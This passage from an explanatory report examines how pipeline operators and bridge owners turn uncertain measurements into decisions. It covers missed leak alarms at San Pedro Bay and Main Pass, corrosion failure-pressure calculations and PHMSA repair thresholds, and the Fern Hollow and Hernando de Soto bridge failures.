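The system also gave the wrong location, placing the leak at "Mile 0", on the platform, when the pipe had cracked on the seabed miles away. A worker checked the pumps, the meters and the pipe down to the waterline and found no oil. This strengthened the belief that the alarms were false, although the check ruled out only a leak on the platform. The system estimated location from two pressure meters, one at each end of the pipeline. According to Beta's spill plan, the estimate would be accurate to within about 5 percent of the distance from the meters only for leaks larger than a fifth of the flow, and errors would be larger for smaller leaks.

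According to NTSB's timeline, a leak alarm came 10 to 17 minutes after each of the seven restarts. Temporary interference on a radio link would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, but a problem caused by restarting the pump might. That is a reason to use a test that does not depend on restarting it.

The crew ran another test from about 12:20 to 2:20 a.m., comparing the meters by hand, and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were going missing. They stopped the pump and sent a boat along the route, but its crew had to search in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights. When the boat's crew reported finding nothing at 5:10 a.m., the controller restarted the line. An eighth alarm sounded 17 minutes later.

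Better evidence already existed outside the control room. The crew of a passing vessel had reported a slick two miles long the previous evening, and a satellite image taken at 6:58 p.m. showed a possible slick less than 3 miles from the pipeline. Both reports went to the National Response Center, which takes spill reports for the federal government. The center did not pass them to Beta, and it was not required to do so.

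NTSB attributed the delay mainly to poor training. The controllers had not practised on a simulator or received formal training on the leak detection system, and Beta could not show that it had rehearsed an emergency shutdown in any of the previous five years. The dayshift controller had slept about two hours the night before, but NTSB judged that poor training explained the response better than fatigue did. PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, estimated that about 34 barrels escaped in the five minutes after the first alarm, or about 6 percent of the total.

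### Main Pass: readings without an alarm

In November 2023, an 18-inch pipeline in the Main Pass area, off the Louisiana coast, spilled about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil, more than Line 6B did. The seabed had moved and pulled on a fitting until its seal failed. Third Coast Infrastructure owns the pipeline, and its affiliate Panther Operating Company runs it.

According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025), the controller saw the pressure changing about 45 minutes after his shift began at 6 p.m. Less oil was leaving the line than entering it, and at around 12:30 a.m. the outflow fell to zero. The controller said that his supervisor had recommended keeping the line running as the pressure dropped. Even after the outflow stopped, the controller and his colleagues blamed faulty equipment. The day shift noticed the trend and began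 shutting down the line at about 6:30 a.m., finishing by 9 a.m.

At about that time people saw oil on the water, and the company reported the leak 10 minutes later, Insurance Journal (2023) reported.

Accounts differ on how long the delay lasted. NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* puts the start of the release at about 7 p.m. and finds that the SCADA data pointed to a leak for over 11 hours without setting off an alert, which matches the time until the day shift began to act. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution gives "nearly 13 hours" from the first signs on the gauges, but in its own timeline the shutdown began after almost 12 hours and finished after more than 14. The regulator's announcement of a fine gives no duration.

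Third Coast's SCADA system had no alarm for a mismatch between the oil entering and leaving the line, so the controller had to notice the pattern and trust it. Even a very insensitive alarm would have sounded, because oil was still entering the line and none was coming out, an imbalance of 100 percent of the flow. After the accident the company added a leak alarm, with a tolerance based on past flows, and began installing leak detection software.

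On January 5, 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Record Fine Against Pipeline Operator* (2026) announced a proposed penalty of $9,622,054 against Panther, or about $8.75 for each gallon spilled. It was the largest penalty PHMSA had ever proposed. The alleged violations cover leak detection, emergency response and managing risks to the pipe. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the agency also faulted the company for not establishing proper emergency procedures, and quoted a safety group's view that penalties deter only when breaking the rules costs more than following them.

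### Twin Oaks: a leak too slow for the meters

Residents smelled a leak from Sunoco's Twin Oaks refined-fuel pipeline in Pennsylvania before the company found it in January 2025. By then fuel had been escaping for at least 16 months. PHMSA later issued an order to the company, and crews excavated more of the line.

A volume balance is nearly useless against a leak this slow. On the 100,000-barrel line described above, a leak of one barrel a day would be 0.001 percent of the flow, a thousandth of a 1 percent threshold. In 16 months it would release almost 490 barrels, or about 20,000 gallons. Comparing the meters over a longer period would not help, because the leak is far smaller than the meters' bias. Better training for controllers would not help either, because the leak would not trigger an alarm. An operator has to find such leaks with sensors near the pipe, with patrols, with tests on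 a closed line, or by taking complaints about smells seriously.

### Who notices a leak first

The study that Shaw and Phillips presented tallied who or what first identified each of 197 releases from American liquid pipelines between January 2010 and early July 2012. All 197 were on pipeline rights-of-way. Releases inside the operators' own sites were counted separately.

| First identified by | Releases | Share |
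|---|---|---|
| Leak detection software or SCADA data | 23 | 12% |
| Controller | 10 | 5% |
| Local operating staff and contractors | 38 | 19% |
| Air or ground patrols | 14 | 7% |
| Members of the public | 45 | 23% |
| Emergency responders | 14 | 7% |
| The third party that caused the accident | 11 | 6% |
| Pressure or leak tests | 2 | 1% |
| Other | 8 | 4% |
| Not recorded | 32 | 16% |

Control rooms, meaning software and controllers together, identified 17 percent of the releases, and the public identified 23 percent. Leaving out the 32 releases with no record raises these shares to 20 and 27 percent. Control rooms identified 16 percent of releases from gas transmission lines. They identified less than 1 percent of releases from the gas distribution lines that serve homes, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems* (2012),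 which summarises a New York Times report.

These shares do not measure how often leak detection software works, because they include spills too small for a volume balance to register and lines that may have had no such software. A digger driver who punctures a pipe will also usually know before any software detects the leak. A fair test would count only leaks above each system's stated detection limit, but the published shares do not separate those leaks from the rest.

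The industry's trade associations had other objections to the draft. They complained that it drew no general lessons from the accidents, such as common faults in staffing, procedures and technology, and doubted that some methods used on liquid lines could work on gas lines (API/AOPL 2012).

The figures are more than 14 years old, but they still support the case for giving control rooms a quick way to receive reports from the public. At Marshall and San Pedro Bay, outsiders noticed the oil or its smell many hours before the operator knew about the leak.

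### Alarm fatigue and the base rate

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to an alarm after many false ones. It is partly a reasonable inference. Suppose a pipeline leaks once in ten years, its software detects 95 percent of leaks, and it also raises one false alarm a week. In ten years there will be about 520 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

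0.95/(0.95 + 520) = 0.0018

or about 1 in 550. A controller who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.8 percent of the time, and might retire without ever having been wrong.

The calculation assumes the controller knows nothing else about the alarm. Further evidence should change the odds of a leak, which start at about 1 to 547. If comparing the meters by hand shows a persistent shortfall in 90 percent of real leaks and only 1 percent of false alarms, finding a shortfall multiplies the odds by 90, which makes a leak about 14 percent likely.

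A weak test should barely change the estimated odds of a leak. If a boat crew searching at night would miss the oil in 80 percent of real leaks, a report of no oil multiplies the odds by 0.8, which lowers the chance of a leak from 14 to about 12 percent. At San Pedro Bay, the controller restarted the pump after a search of this kind, even though the shortfall at the meters was still unexplained.

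Reducing false alarms from one a week to one a month raises the chance that an alarm is real from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 127. Raising the alarm threshold would achieve this, but the system would miss more small leaks. Shaw and Phillips recommend combining methods that work on different principles, which is less likely to require that trade-off. For instance, water in the oil might distort a volume balance, but it would not trigger a hydrocarbon sensor on the seabed.

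### Rules that require stopping first

Some operators have rules that require controllers to shut down unless they can rule out a leak. The case for such a rule does not depend on most alarms being real. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss that stopping would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

With the odds above, *L* has to be more than 547 times *C*. The San Pedro Bay spill cost $160 million. If stopping at once would have avoided only half of that, stopping for every weekly false alarm would have been worthwhile as long as each stop cost less than about $146,000. With a false alarm every day, the limit falls to about $21,000. A stop-first rule therefore becomes harder to justify and enforce as false alarms become more frequent.

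Stopping also carries some risk. Line 6B broke during a shutdown, less than a minute after the controller had raised the pressure at a valve downstream, and repeated stops and starts add pressure cycles that make fatigue cracks grow. These are reasons to stop in a controlled way and to avoid repeated restarts as a method of diagnosis, but they are not much of a reason to keep pumping into a line that may be leaking.

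Enbridge and Beta already had stopping rules, but neither worked. At Enbridge, staff could set aside the 10-minute limit with a draft procedure and a phone call. Beta's controllers stopped the pump after each alarm, sometimes half an hour or more later, but they did not close the valves, and they restarted the pump whenever the alarm cleared. An alarm that depends on flow can clear because the flow has stopped, even if the pipe is still leaking.

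A useful rule should therefore cover restarting the pipeline as well as stopping it. It should specify what evidence rules out a leak and who can accept that evidence, and that person should not be under pressure to deliver oil. One suitable test is to close the valves and watch the pressure in each section. If the line is sound, the pressure should fall only slowly and predictably as the oil cools. If the line is leaking, the pressure should keep falling towards the pressure outside, although a very small leak may be hard to distinguish from cooling. The test needs no flow, so start-up effects and disagreement between meters cannot distort the result.

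Controllers also need practice, because few will ever see a real rupture. After a 2005 study, the NTSB recommended that pipeline companies review their alarms and train controllers on simulated leaks, and PHMSA changed its rules in response. Those rules were in force when the San Pedro Bay alarms sounded, and PHMSA found that Beta had not complied with them.

The evidence for stop-first rules comes from accidents, where the alarm or abnormal reading turned out to be real. Accident reports do not count the needless shutdowns such rules would cause on lines that never leak. Operators hold the records of those shutdowns, and comparing false alarms, shutdown lengths and spill sizes between companies with strict and loose rules would settle much of the argument about cost.

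## Turning a measurement into a decision to repair, restrict or close

Engineers usually have more time to respond to a report of corrosion or a weakened girder than to a leak alarm. They put the measured damage into a formula and compare the result with a limit. If the result is outside the limit, they repair the damage, lower the pressure, post a weight limit or close the structure. A small measurement error can push the result across the limit, and some formulas magnify the error.

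### Failure pressure of a corroded pipe

Pressure inside a pipe stretches the wall around its circumference, which creates *hoop stress*. Technical Toolboxes' *The Development of the Modified B31G Criterion, RSTRENG* gives the base equation that American operators use to predict the hoop stress at which a corroded pipe fails. In the version called *modified B31G*, it becomes

*S* = *F* × (1 − 0.85*d*/*t*) / (1 − 0.85*d*/(*tM*))

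The terms are:

- *S*, the hoop stress at failure.
- *F*, the *flow stress* at which the steel gives way. Modified B31G takes it as the steel's specified minimum yield strength plus 10,000 psi.
- *d*, the greatest depth of the corrosion, and *t*, the full wall thickness.
- 0.85, the assumed shape of the damage. The missing metal fills 85 percent of a rectangle as long and as deep as the corrosion.
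- *M*, the *Folias factor*, which allows for the way a thinned patch bulges outward. It equals √(1 + 0.6275*z* − 0.003375*z*²), where *z* = *L*²/(*Dt*), *L* is the length of the corrosion along the pipe and *D* is the pipe's diameter. This form applies up to *z* = 50.

The failure pressure is then *P* = 2*tS*/*D*.

Suppose a gas pipeline is 600 mm across with an 8 mm wall, a yield strength of 52,000 psi and a maximum operating pressure of 1,000 psi. A tool reports corrosion 200 mm long, with a depth of 50 percent of the wall thickness, plus or minus 10 percentage points. Then *z* is 8.33, *M* is 2.45, *S* is about 43,100 psi and the failure pressure is 1,150 psi.

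The regulator, PHMSA, sets repair deadlines by the *failure pressure ratio*, which is the predicted failure pressure divided by the maximum operating pressure. On gas lines, operators must respond immediately if the ratio is 1.1 or less. In the least populated areas, they must respond within a year or two if it is above 1.1 but no more than 1.39.

| Depth of corrosion | Failure pressure | Ratio | Deadline on a gas line |
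|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (reading minus tolerance) | 1,267 psi | 1.27 | One or two years |
| 50% (reading) | 1,150 psi | 1.15 | One or two years |
| 60% (reading plus tolerance) | 1,023 psi | 1.02 | Immediate |
| 70% (reading plus twice the tolerance) | 885 psi | 0.88 | Immediate |

The decision changes at a depth of 54 percent, only four percentage points more than the reading. In the last row, the pipe would burst below its permitted pressure.

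The same error in measured depth changes the predicted failure pressure more when the corrosion is deeper. In the pipe above, an increase in depth from 30 to 40 percent lowers that pressure by 108 psi, while an increase from 60 to 70 percent lowers it by 139 psi. A 10-point error in depth changes the pressure by 8 to 14 percent. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2026) gives a simpler example. It allows 10 percent for tool inaccuracy on a predicted failure pressure of 1,390 psi, which gives a range of 1,251 to 1,529 psi.

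An error in length can change the decision too. If the corrosion is 50 percent deep but 300 mm long, the failure pressure is 1,086 psi and the ratio is 1.09, which requires an immediate response. If the vendor's software splits that patch into three patches of 100 mm, each one has a calculated failure pressure of about 1,320 psi, and the defect looks much less urgent.

The formula has errors of its own. The original B31G uses a flow stress of 1.1 times the yield strength, assumes that missing metal fills two thirds of the rectangle, and has a simpler Folias factor. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Evaluating Corroded Pipe*, engineers knew even then that this flow stress was substantially too low. Which method is most conservative depends on the defect, although Technical Toolboxes' *B31.G Modified B31G and RSTRENG Background* gives that label to the original. For the 200 mm patch, the original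 gives a lower pressure than the modified version at 30 percent depth (1,315 against 1,375 psi) but a higher one at 60 percent (1,070 against 1,023 psi).

Both can also overestimate the strength of real pipe. According to a report for PHMSA by the consultancy GL Industrial Services, an industry review of burst tests in 2000 found cases where pipe burst below the predicted pressure. An earlier issue of the report, from when the firm was called Advantica, describes the concern as applying to relatively deep corrosion in higher-strength pipe. Adding the tool's tolerance to the measured depth does not correct that error.

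For cracks, the failure pressure also depends on the steel's *toughness*, its resistance to tearing, which inspection tools do not report. The gas rules supply default values for operators who lack toughness records. PHMSA proposes to raise the default for cracks in the pipe body from 13 to 19 foot-pounds, based on a larger set of tests. Assuming a higher toughness raises a crack's predicted failure pressure, so some cracks would move to a later deadline without being measured again.

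### Repair thresholds and tool tolerance in US rules

PHMSA published its proposal on July 8, 2026, and took comments until September 8. The table compares the main current limits with the proposed ones. The oil rules cover lines in higher-risk places, which make up about 41 percent of the mileage.

| | Gas, current | Gas, proposed | Oil, current | Oil, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion: immediate response | Ratio up to 1.1, or over 80% deep | No change | Ratio below 1.0, or over 80% deep | Ratio up to 1.1, or over 80% deep |
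| Cracks: immediate response | 50% deep | Ratio up to 1.1, or 70% deep | No set limit | Ratio up to 1.1, or 70% deep |
| Next deadline | One year in higher-risk areas, two elsewhere | No change | 60 or 180 days | One year |

The two ratios come from design practice. Advantica notes that 1.1 matches the pressure at which operators test a common class of gas pipeline with water. The ratio of 1.39 is 1/0.72, because the design rules for most lines limit hoop stress to 72 percent of yield strength.

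Under the current oil rule, the example defect would not need an immediate response even at 60 percent depth, because its ratio would still be 1.02. The proposal would close that gap, but it would also give oil operators a year for many defects they must now deal with in 60 or 180 days.

Federal rules require operators to account for tool tolerance but do not fix the number of points to add. PHMSA revised its assessment rules for gas and oil lines in 2019. The main gas rule, published on October 1 (Federal Register, 2019), added a section on calculating failure pressure. The current text (FindLaw) requires operators to "explicitly analyze and account for uncertainties" in reported results, including tool tolerance and detection thresholds. The oil rules also require operators to consider tool tolerance when they assess a line. Enbridge left the tolerance out of its 2005 calculation for Line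 6B, before these revisions.

An alternative is to build the tolerance into the threshold. In 2022 PHMSA required an immediate response to gas pipeline cracks with a ratio of 1.25 or less, partly because it feared that tool error could use up the whole margin at 1.1. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2024 because PHMSA had not properly weighed its costs and benefits. The 2026 proposal uses 1.1 but requires a subject matter expert to run the analysis and include the tolerance. In the corrosion example, ten points of depth lowered the ratio by 0.13, more than the 0.1 between 1.1 and failure at full pressure, so the lower threshold is safe only if operators include the tolerance.

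PHMSA supports its case by saying that the accuracy of corrosion tools has improved from plus or minus 10 percent of wall thickness in 2000 to plus or minus 0.03 inches (0.76 mm) today. But 0.76 mm is 9.5 percent of an 8 mm wall, which is barely an improvement, and 12 percent of a 6.35 mm wall like Line 6B's, which is worse. Depth accuracy has improved meaningfully only on thicker pipe, although the newer tools do find more defects.

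The thresholds also control temporary pressure limits. Until an operator makes a permanent repair, the proposal would allow either a 20 percent pressure cut or a limit equal to the failure pressure times a design factor. For the example pipe, the first option gives 800 psi. With a design factor of 0.72, the second gives 828 psi at the reported depth and 737 psi with the tolerance added to that depth.

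### Growth rates and the next inspection

Operators leave shallower corrosion in service and inspect it again later. To choose the date, they estimate how fast it is growing. Suppose a tool measured the depth of a small pit in an oil pipeline as 30 percent of the wall thickness and, four years later, as 38 percent. The apparent growth rate is 2 percent of the wall thickness a year.

If the tool meets the tolerance described earlier for Line 901, each reading has a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The difference between two independent readings then has a standard deviation of 7.8 × √2, or about 11 points. Dividing by four years gives the growth rate an uncertainty of about 2.8 percent a year, which is larger than the rate, so the pit may not have grown at all or may be growing at 5 percent a year.

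If the operator has to repair the pit at 50 percent depth, the pit can deepen by another 12 percentage points first. At 2 points a year, that takes six years, and the federal limit of five years between inspections of higher-risk oil lines looks sufficient. At 4.8 points a year, one standard deviation faster, it takes two and a half years. Many engineering standards halve the calculated life as a safety measure, which puts the next inspection three years away at the slower rate and about 15 months away at the faster one.

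The forecast is worse than the growth rate alone suggests, because an error in the latest reading affects both the starting depth and the rate. If σ is the standard deviation of one reading, *G* is the number of years between the two readings and *T* is the number of years ahead, the standard deviation of the forecast depth is

σ√((1 + *T*/*G*)² + (*T*/*G*)²)

The pit's forecast depth in five years is 48 percent of the wall thickness, with a standard deviation of 20 points. That implies a 46 percent chance that it will be deeper than 50 percent by then, and about a 5 percent chance that it will be deeper than 80 percent. Knowledge of ordinary corrosion rates would narrow that range, since pits do not get shallower and few grow very fast, but fast growth is plausible. At 0.42 mm a year, the consultant's high estimate for Line 901, corrosion would remove about 5 percent of an 8 mm wall annually.

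Scatter also makes unchanged pits appear to grow. Among 1,000 pits that had not changed, about 100 would appear to be growing faster than 3.5 percent a year. An operator who dug up the pits with the highest apparent growth rates would excavate many of these first.

A longer interval between runs reduces the uncertainty in the growth rate because the same reading error is spread over more years. The two runs would have to be about nine years apart to distinguish a growth rate of 2 percent a year from zero at the usual 95 percent level. That is longer than the legal maximum interval for higher-risk lines, which is five years for oil and seven for gas. Averaging 25 pits in the same soil would cut the uncertainty in their mean rate to about 0.6 percent a year if their errors were independent, but a leak starts at the fastest-growing pit.

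Digging up the pipe and measuring the pit directly removes the error in the latest reading. Only the error in the older reading remains, so the standard deviation of the five-year forecast falls from 20 points to about 10. By then the operator has paid for the excavation and has little reason not to repair the pipe.

### Load ratings for bridges

A bridge's *load rating* is a calculation of the traffic load it can safely carry. Engineers express it as a *rating factor* for a standard truck:

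RF = (*C* − *A*₁*D*) / (*A*₂*L*(1 + *I*))

*C* is the capacity of a part of the bridge, *D* is the force in that part from the *dead load* (the weight of the bridge itself), and *L* is the force in it from the truck. *I* allows for the jolt of a moving vehicle, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are safety factors. A rating factor of at least 1 means the truck can cross. The part with the lowest rating factor sets the rating for the whole bridge.

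The rating factor is the capacity left over after the dead load, divided by the load from the truck. If the capacity is 100 units, and the dead load and the truck take 50 and 40 units after the safety factors, the rating factor is (100 − 50)/40, or 1.25. The table shows the rating factor if the steel has lost 15 percent of its capacity, if the dead load is 20 percent higher than assumed, or both. The last column multiplies the rating factor by 40 tons, the weight of the heaviest truck that Pennsylvania allows without a permit.

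| | Capacity | Dead load | Rating factor | Approximate safe load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 100 | 50 | 1.25 | 50 tons |
| Dead load 20% higher | 100 | 60 | 1.00 | 40 tons |
| Capacity 15% lower | 85 | 50 | 0.88 | 35 tons |
| Both | 85 | 60 | 0.63 | 25 tons |

Neither error looks alarming alone, but together they halve the rating. The effect is larger on a bridge that uses most of its capacity to carry its own weight. If the dead load took 80 of the 100 units, a 15 percent loss of capacity would cut the rating factor by 75 percent.

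### The Fern Hollow Bridge

NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) describes errors of both kinds in the load rating of a Pittsburgh bridge. The 447-foot (136 m) bridge stood on four sloping steel legs. In 2013 inspectors asked for an urgent analysis of its stability without the deteriorated cross-braces between the legs. An engineering firm did the analysis in 2014, and the bridge received a weight limit of 26 tons. On January 28, 2022, it fell about 100 feet into a park, carrying a bus and four other vehicles. Another vehicle drove off the broken edge. Two people were seriously injured.

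The 2014 analysis assumed 3 inches of asphalt on the deck, the thickness given in the 2013 inspection report. After the collapse, investigators measured nearly twice as much. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) calculated that the real dead load was 17.2 percent higher than in the analysis. The city's paving records were too poor to show when the extra asphalt was added.

The analysis also overestimated the legs' resistance to buckling. A slender column's buckling load is proportional to 1/*k*², where the *k-factor* depends on how firmly the column's ends are held. In textbook cases, *k* is 0.5 if neither end can rotate and 1 if both can, so using 0.5 when 1 is correct overstates the buckling load fourfold. The firm assumed that the legs could not rotate at either end and had support from the side, but only steel cables, which the city had added when the braces deteriorated, steadied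 them. The legs were not ideal columns, so the firm's error was probably smaller than fourfold.

The third error was that the analysis averaged the steel missing from the corrosion holes over the whole leg. If 1 metre of a 20-metre leg has lost 60 percent of its steel, this method gives an average loss of 3 percent, but the leg will break at the bad metre. Nobody analysed the tie plate near the foot of each leg, where the collapse began. On the southwest leg, much of this plate had only about an eighth of its original 19 mm thickness left.

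With all three errors corrected, the limit would have been under 3 tons, and federal rules require owners to close a bridge that cannot carry 3 tons. The bus on the bridge weighed about 22 tons, which was within the posted limit but more than seven times the corrected one.

The asphalt alone would not have caused the bridge to collapse. In NTSB's computer model, legs without corrosion could carry trucks of legal weight even with 6 inches of asphalt, but the corroded southwest leg was too weak with either 3 or 6 inches.

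Inspectors had described much of the corrosion. In 2005 they recorded a 2-by-4-inch hole in the southwest leg. By 2013 an area of 11 by 11 inches had no steel left, and in 2021 it measured 12 by 12. From 2007 to 2021, nearly every report recommended repairing the holes or the corroded stiffeners, the steel plates that brace the legs, but the city never did. It also never carried out a 2009 plan to clean the lower legs and coat them against rust, and it cleared the blocked drains only once. Water from those drains was running down the legs and worsening the corrosion.

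The priority codes help explain this. Inspectors gave the leg repairs a code of 2, which meant they were due within 24 months. The state's tracking reports covered only codes 0 and 1, and the city completed the jobs with those codes, which included replacing signs and removing a light pole. If the inspection plans had listed the legs as fracture-critical, state guidance would have supported a code of 0 for the holes, with a seven-day deadline.

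The inspectors also measured without cleaning off the rust, which makes steel look thicker than it is, and did not record the remaining thickness. From 2019 to 2021 they put all four legs in the worst condition category, which calls for a structural review, but nobody carried one out. NTSB doubted that better measurements alone would have changed the city's response, because the city had not repaired holes already reported to it. The city would have found it harder to postpone acting on a correct load rating, which would have required closure. The state can close a city's bridge even though it cannot force the city to repair it.

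Engineers and inspectors, not automated sensors, supplied all the wrong inputs at Fern Hollow, but sensors could have corrected some of them. Ground-penetrating radar can measure asphalt thickness without drilling, although standing water, road salt and freezing temperatures limit it. NTSB (2024) recommended federal guidance on such methods. Laser scans mapped the remaining steel after the collapse and could have done so before it if someone had first cleaned off the rust. But an engineer who averaged an accurate scan over the whole leg would still have made the third error.

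Other Pennsylvania bridges had load rating problems like Fern Hollow's. In a federal review of 19 of the state's bridge files for the year to March 2022, seven load ratings were inaccurate, relied on invalid assumptions or had serious gaps in their documentation. After Pittsburgh updated its ratings, it closed the Charles Anderson Bridge in February 2023 and restricted lanes on two other bridges.

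### Safety margins, probabilities and the cost of each error

Most of these rules rely on *conservative bounds*. The engineer replaces an uncertain value with a pessimistic one, such as the reported depth plus the tolerance, and compares the result with a threshold that has its own margin. The method is quick, and a regulator can check it. But it does not give the chance of failure, and combining the greatest depth with the greatest length and the weakest steel can condemn sound pipe.

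*Probabilistic assessment* keeps the whole range of possible values. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) applies it to an offshore pipeline with a wall about 20 mm thick. The standard deviation is 3 percent for wall thickness and 6 percent for steel strength. Defect length and pressure also have distributions, and defect depth comes from observations. In the model, the pipe bursts when the pressure exceeds its capacity, and the result is the probability that this happens.

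A simplified version works for the gas pipeline example, counting only the error in depth. The reading was 50 percent, and the pipe would fail at its maximum pressure if the true depth were about 62 percent or more. With a standard deviation of 7.8 points, the chance of a true depth that great is about 7 percent. With the 12.7-point standard deviation of the tool used on Line 901, it would be about 18 percent. Both estimates are probably too high, since most steel is stronger than its specified minimum.

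The bounding method also depends on the tool's stated tolerance, so neither method protects an operator who wrongly believes the tool meets it. An operator who adds 10 points for tolerance and requires a ratio above 1.1 would send every 200 mm defect that reads above 44 percent for immediate response. A defect just under that cut-off has about a 1 percent chance of failing at maximum pressure if the tool meets its specification, and about an 8 percent chance with the Line 901 tool.

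As with leak alarms, an operator can weigh the cost of each error. Digging is worthwhile if *pF* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of failure before the next opportunity to act, *F* is the cost of a failure and *C* is the cost of the dig. In comments to PHMSA, a gas pipeline association estimated that avoiding about 572 unnecessary dent excavations a year would save $85.8 million, or $150,000 each. If a failure would cost $160 million, as the San Pedro Bay spill did, a $150,000 dig is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above about 0.1 percent. If a failure would cost only $5 million, the threshold is 3 percent. The example defect's chance of failure is above both thresholds.

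Needless digs still expose workers to danger, interrupt supply and occupy crews who could be repairing worse defects. One operator told PHMSA that 29 of 31 dents it had analysed in detail had at least 25 years of life left. Another company estimates that it repairs 200 to 300 harmless seam defects a year because the current rule covers any corrosion on a lengthwise weld. PHMSA estimates that its proposal would save operators about $390 million a year.

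The Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group, and the association of state pipeline inspectors warned PHMSA against weakening the existing rules. The inspectors credited those rules with lowering the accident rate. In 2015 NTSB found that the gas rules had kept corrosion failures low, but it found no evidence that accidents overall had declined in the populated areas those rules cover.

An engineering analysis does not always justify postponing a repair. The industry's recommended practice for pipeline dents included quick screening methods for estimating strain. Canada's energy regulator found that these could classify harmful dents as harmless, and the American Petroleum Institute withdrew the table that contained them. PHMSA therefore proposes to let operators postpone dent repairs only after a full computer simulation of the dent's shape and loads. Operators would then divide the predicted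 life by two on gas lines and by five on oil lines, where pressure changes more often and fatigue develops faster.

Closing a bridge needlessly sends drivers and ambulances on a detour, and the owner hears about it at once. Failing to close an unsafe bridge harms no one until it falls, when it endangers the people on it. Before deciding, the owner can often settle the doubt cheaply by coring the asphalt or by cleaning a leg and measuring the steel. Pittsburgh spent $1.199 million on inspecting, maintaining and repairing its bridges from 2018 through 2021, and $1.267 million in the year beginning August 2022, after the collapse.

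## Reviewing what the system recorded

The repair rules and load ratings described above apply only to damage that someone has reported. Cameras record far more than people examine, so a picture can show serious damage for years before anyone notices it. The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis. A fracture in its steel appears in a photograph from 2016 and in a drone video from 2019, but nobody reported it until May 2021.

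### A fracture that began in the factory

The bridge opened in about 1973 and has two arch spans, each 900 feet (274 m) long. Along each side of a span, a hollow steel box called a *tie girder* holds the ends of the arch together, as a string does in a bow. The span has no backup for these girders, so engineers would expect it to fall if one broke completely.

The fracture began in a weld that joins a 35 mm side plate to a thicker one. In *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021) concluded that the fabricator had repaired this weld in two places and that hydrogen in the weld metal had cracked both repairs, probably within hours. One crack was 171 mm long and 27 mm deep. The other was 203 mm long and 33 mm deep, which left about 3 mm of sound steel. Both were on the inside of the box, where nobody could see them.

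The fracture then grew in three stages. The lower crack first ran up and down the plate without reaching its outer face. Some time later the fracture broke through to the outside and into the bottom plate. After May 2019 it cut the rest of the side plate and the top plate. Santosuosso and colleagues found no sign of metal fatigue and blamed a combination of heavy traffic and cold weather, which increases the pull on the girder. When the bridge closed, about 45 percent of the girder's steel was still intact. The weight of the bridge alone stressed that steel to about 88,000 psi, below its yield strength of at least 110,000 psi.

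| When | Who looked, and at what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | A contractor for Tennessee tested the weld with ultrasound | Recorded a small flaw and missed both large cracks |
| 2016 | A kayaker photographed the bridge from the river | Fracture visible in the picture |
| 2016 and 2017 | An Arkansas inspector examined the girder | Not reported |
| 2018 | A second Arkansas inspector examined it | Not reported |
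| May 2019 | A contractor's drone filmed the cables | Fracture visible in the video |
| September 2019 and September 2020 | The first Arkansas inspector examined the girder again | Not reported |
| May 11, 2021 | The contractor returned to inspect the cables | Fracture found |

The fracture may have been visible even earlier. UALR Public Radio describes a 2014 photograph that appears to show it, though officials had not verified the photograph. The Arkansas Department of Transportation (ARDOT), which inspects the bridge, did not interview the people who had examined the bridge in 2014 and 2015.

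### The drone video

Since 2013, ARDOT had employed the engineering firm Michael Baker International to inspect the parts of the bridge above the deck. According to the firm's *Hernando de Soto Bridge Inspections*, the 2019 flights were a trial that compared drones with lifts for inspecting the cables. The drones nearly halved the hours people spent at risk. They also filmed the fractured girder.

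Six days after the bridge closed, ARDOT (2021) explained that the firm had been inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge, "not the metal supports below". Those supports were the job of ARDOT's own inspectors. The video showed the fracture, but neither organisation had asked anyone to look at that part of it. Nobody had mistaken the fracture for a stain, so a sharper camera or a better-trained reviewer would not have prevented the failure. Someone needed to be responsible for checking all the steel in the footage, or for passing the footage to the girder's inspector before his visit four months later.

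The same division of work could have hidden the fracture again in 2021. Michael Baker writes that its team found it "by chance", in a part of the bridge outside the company's scope. The contractor called 911, and the authorities stopped traffic within hours. The bridge did not fully reopen until August 2, after repairs costing about $10 million.

### Why the hands-on inspections missed it

Arkansas inspected this bridge every year because its tie girders had no backup. The inspectors were supposed to come within arm's length of the steel. According to Santosuosso and colleagues, the outer crack probably already extended through all but the top 6.5 inches of the 32-inch side plate in 2016, making it about 65 cm long. That is nearly five times as long as the longest crack in the Purdue trial, where the average inspector found 65 percent of the cracks. Missing a crack that long suggests that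 nobody looked closely at the outer face.

According to ENR's *Repair Work Underway On I-40 Span*, the inspector whom ARDOT dismissed had told his manager that it was "unsafe" to move the under-bridge inspection vehicle's boom along the outside of the girder. The manager replied that this was standard practice, that the vehicle had safety features, and that the inspector had done it himself with a colleague at the controls. Whoever was right about the danger, the inspection report should have recorded that nobody had examined the girder's outer face. ARDOT could then have sent a drone or a climber.

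His account also does not cover 2018. ARDOT's director said in July 2021 that the inspector was "the only inspector who looked at that particular tie girder" from 2016 to 2020, although inspection reports showed otherwise. The department later acknowledged that a different inspector had examined it in 2018. According to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*, that inspector had never worked on that part of the bridge, which ARDOT's internal review blamed on poor management. Two inspectors therefore missed the fracture, so it is hard to attribute the failure to one person's negligence.

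The five yearly inspections probably gave less protection than their number suggests, because one man did four of them. If he avoided the outer face one year, he would probably avoid it the next, so repeating the inspection would do little to correct the omission. Five independent inspections, each with a 65 percent chance of finding the fracture, would all miss it only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.35⁵).

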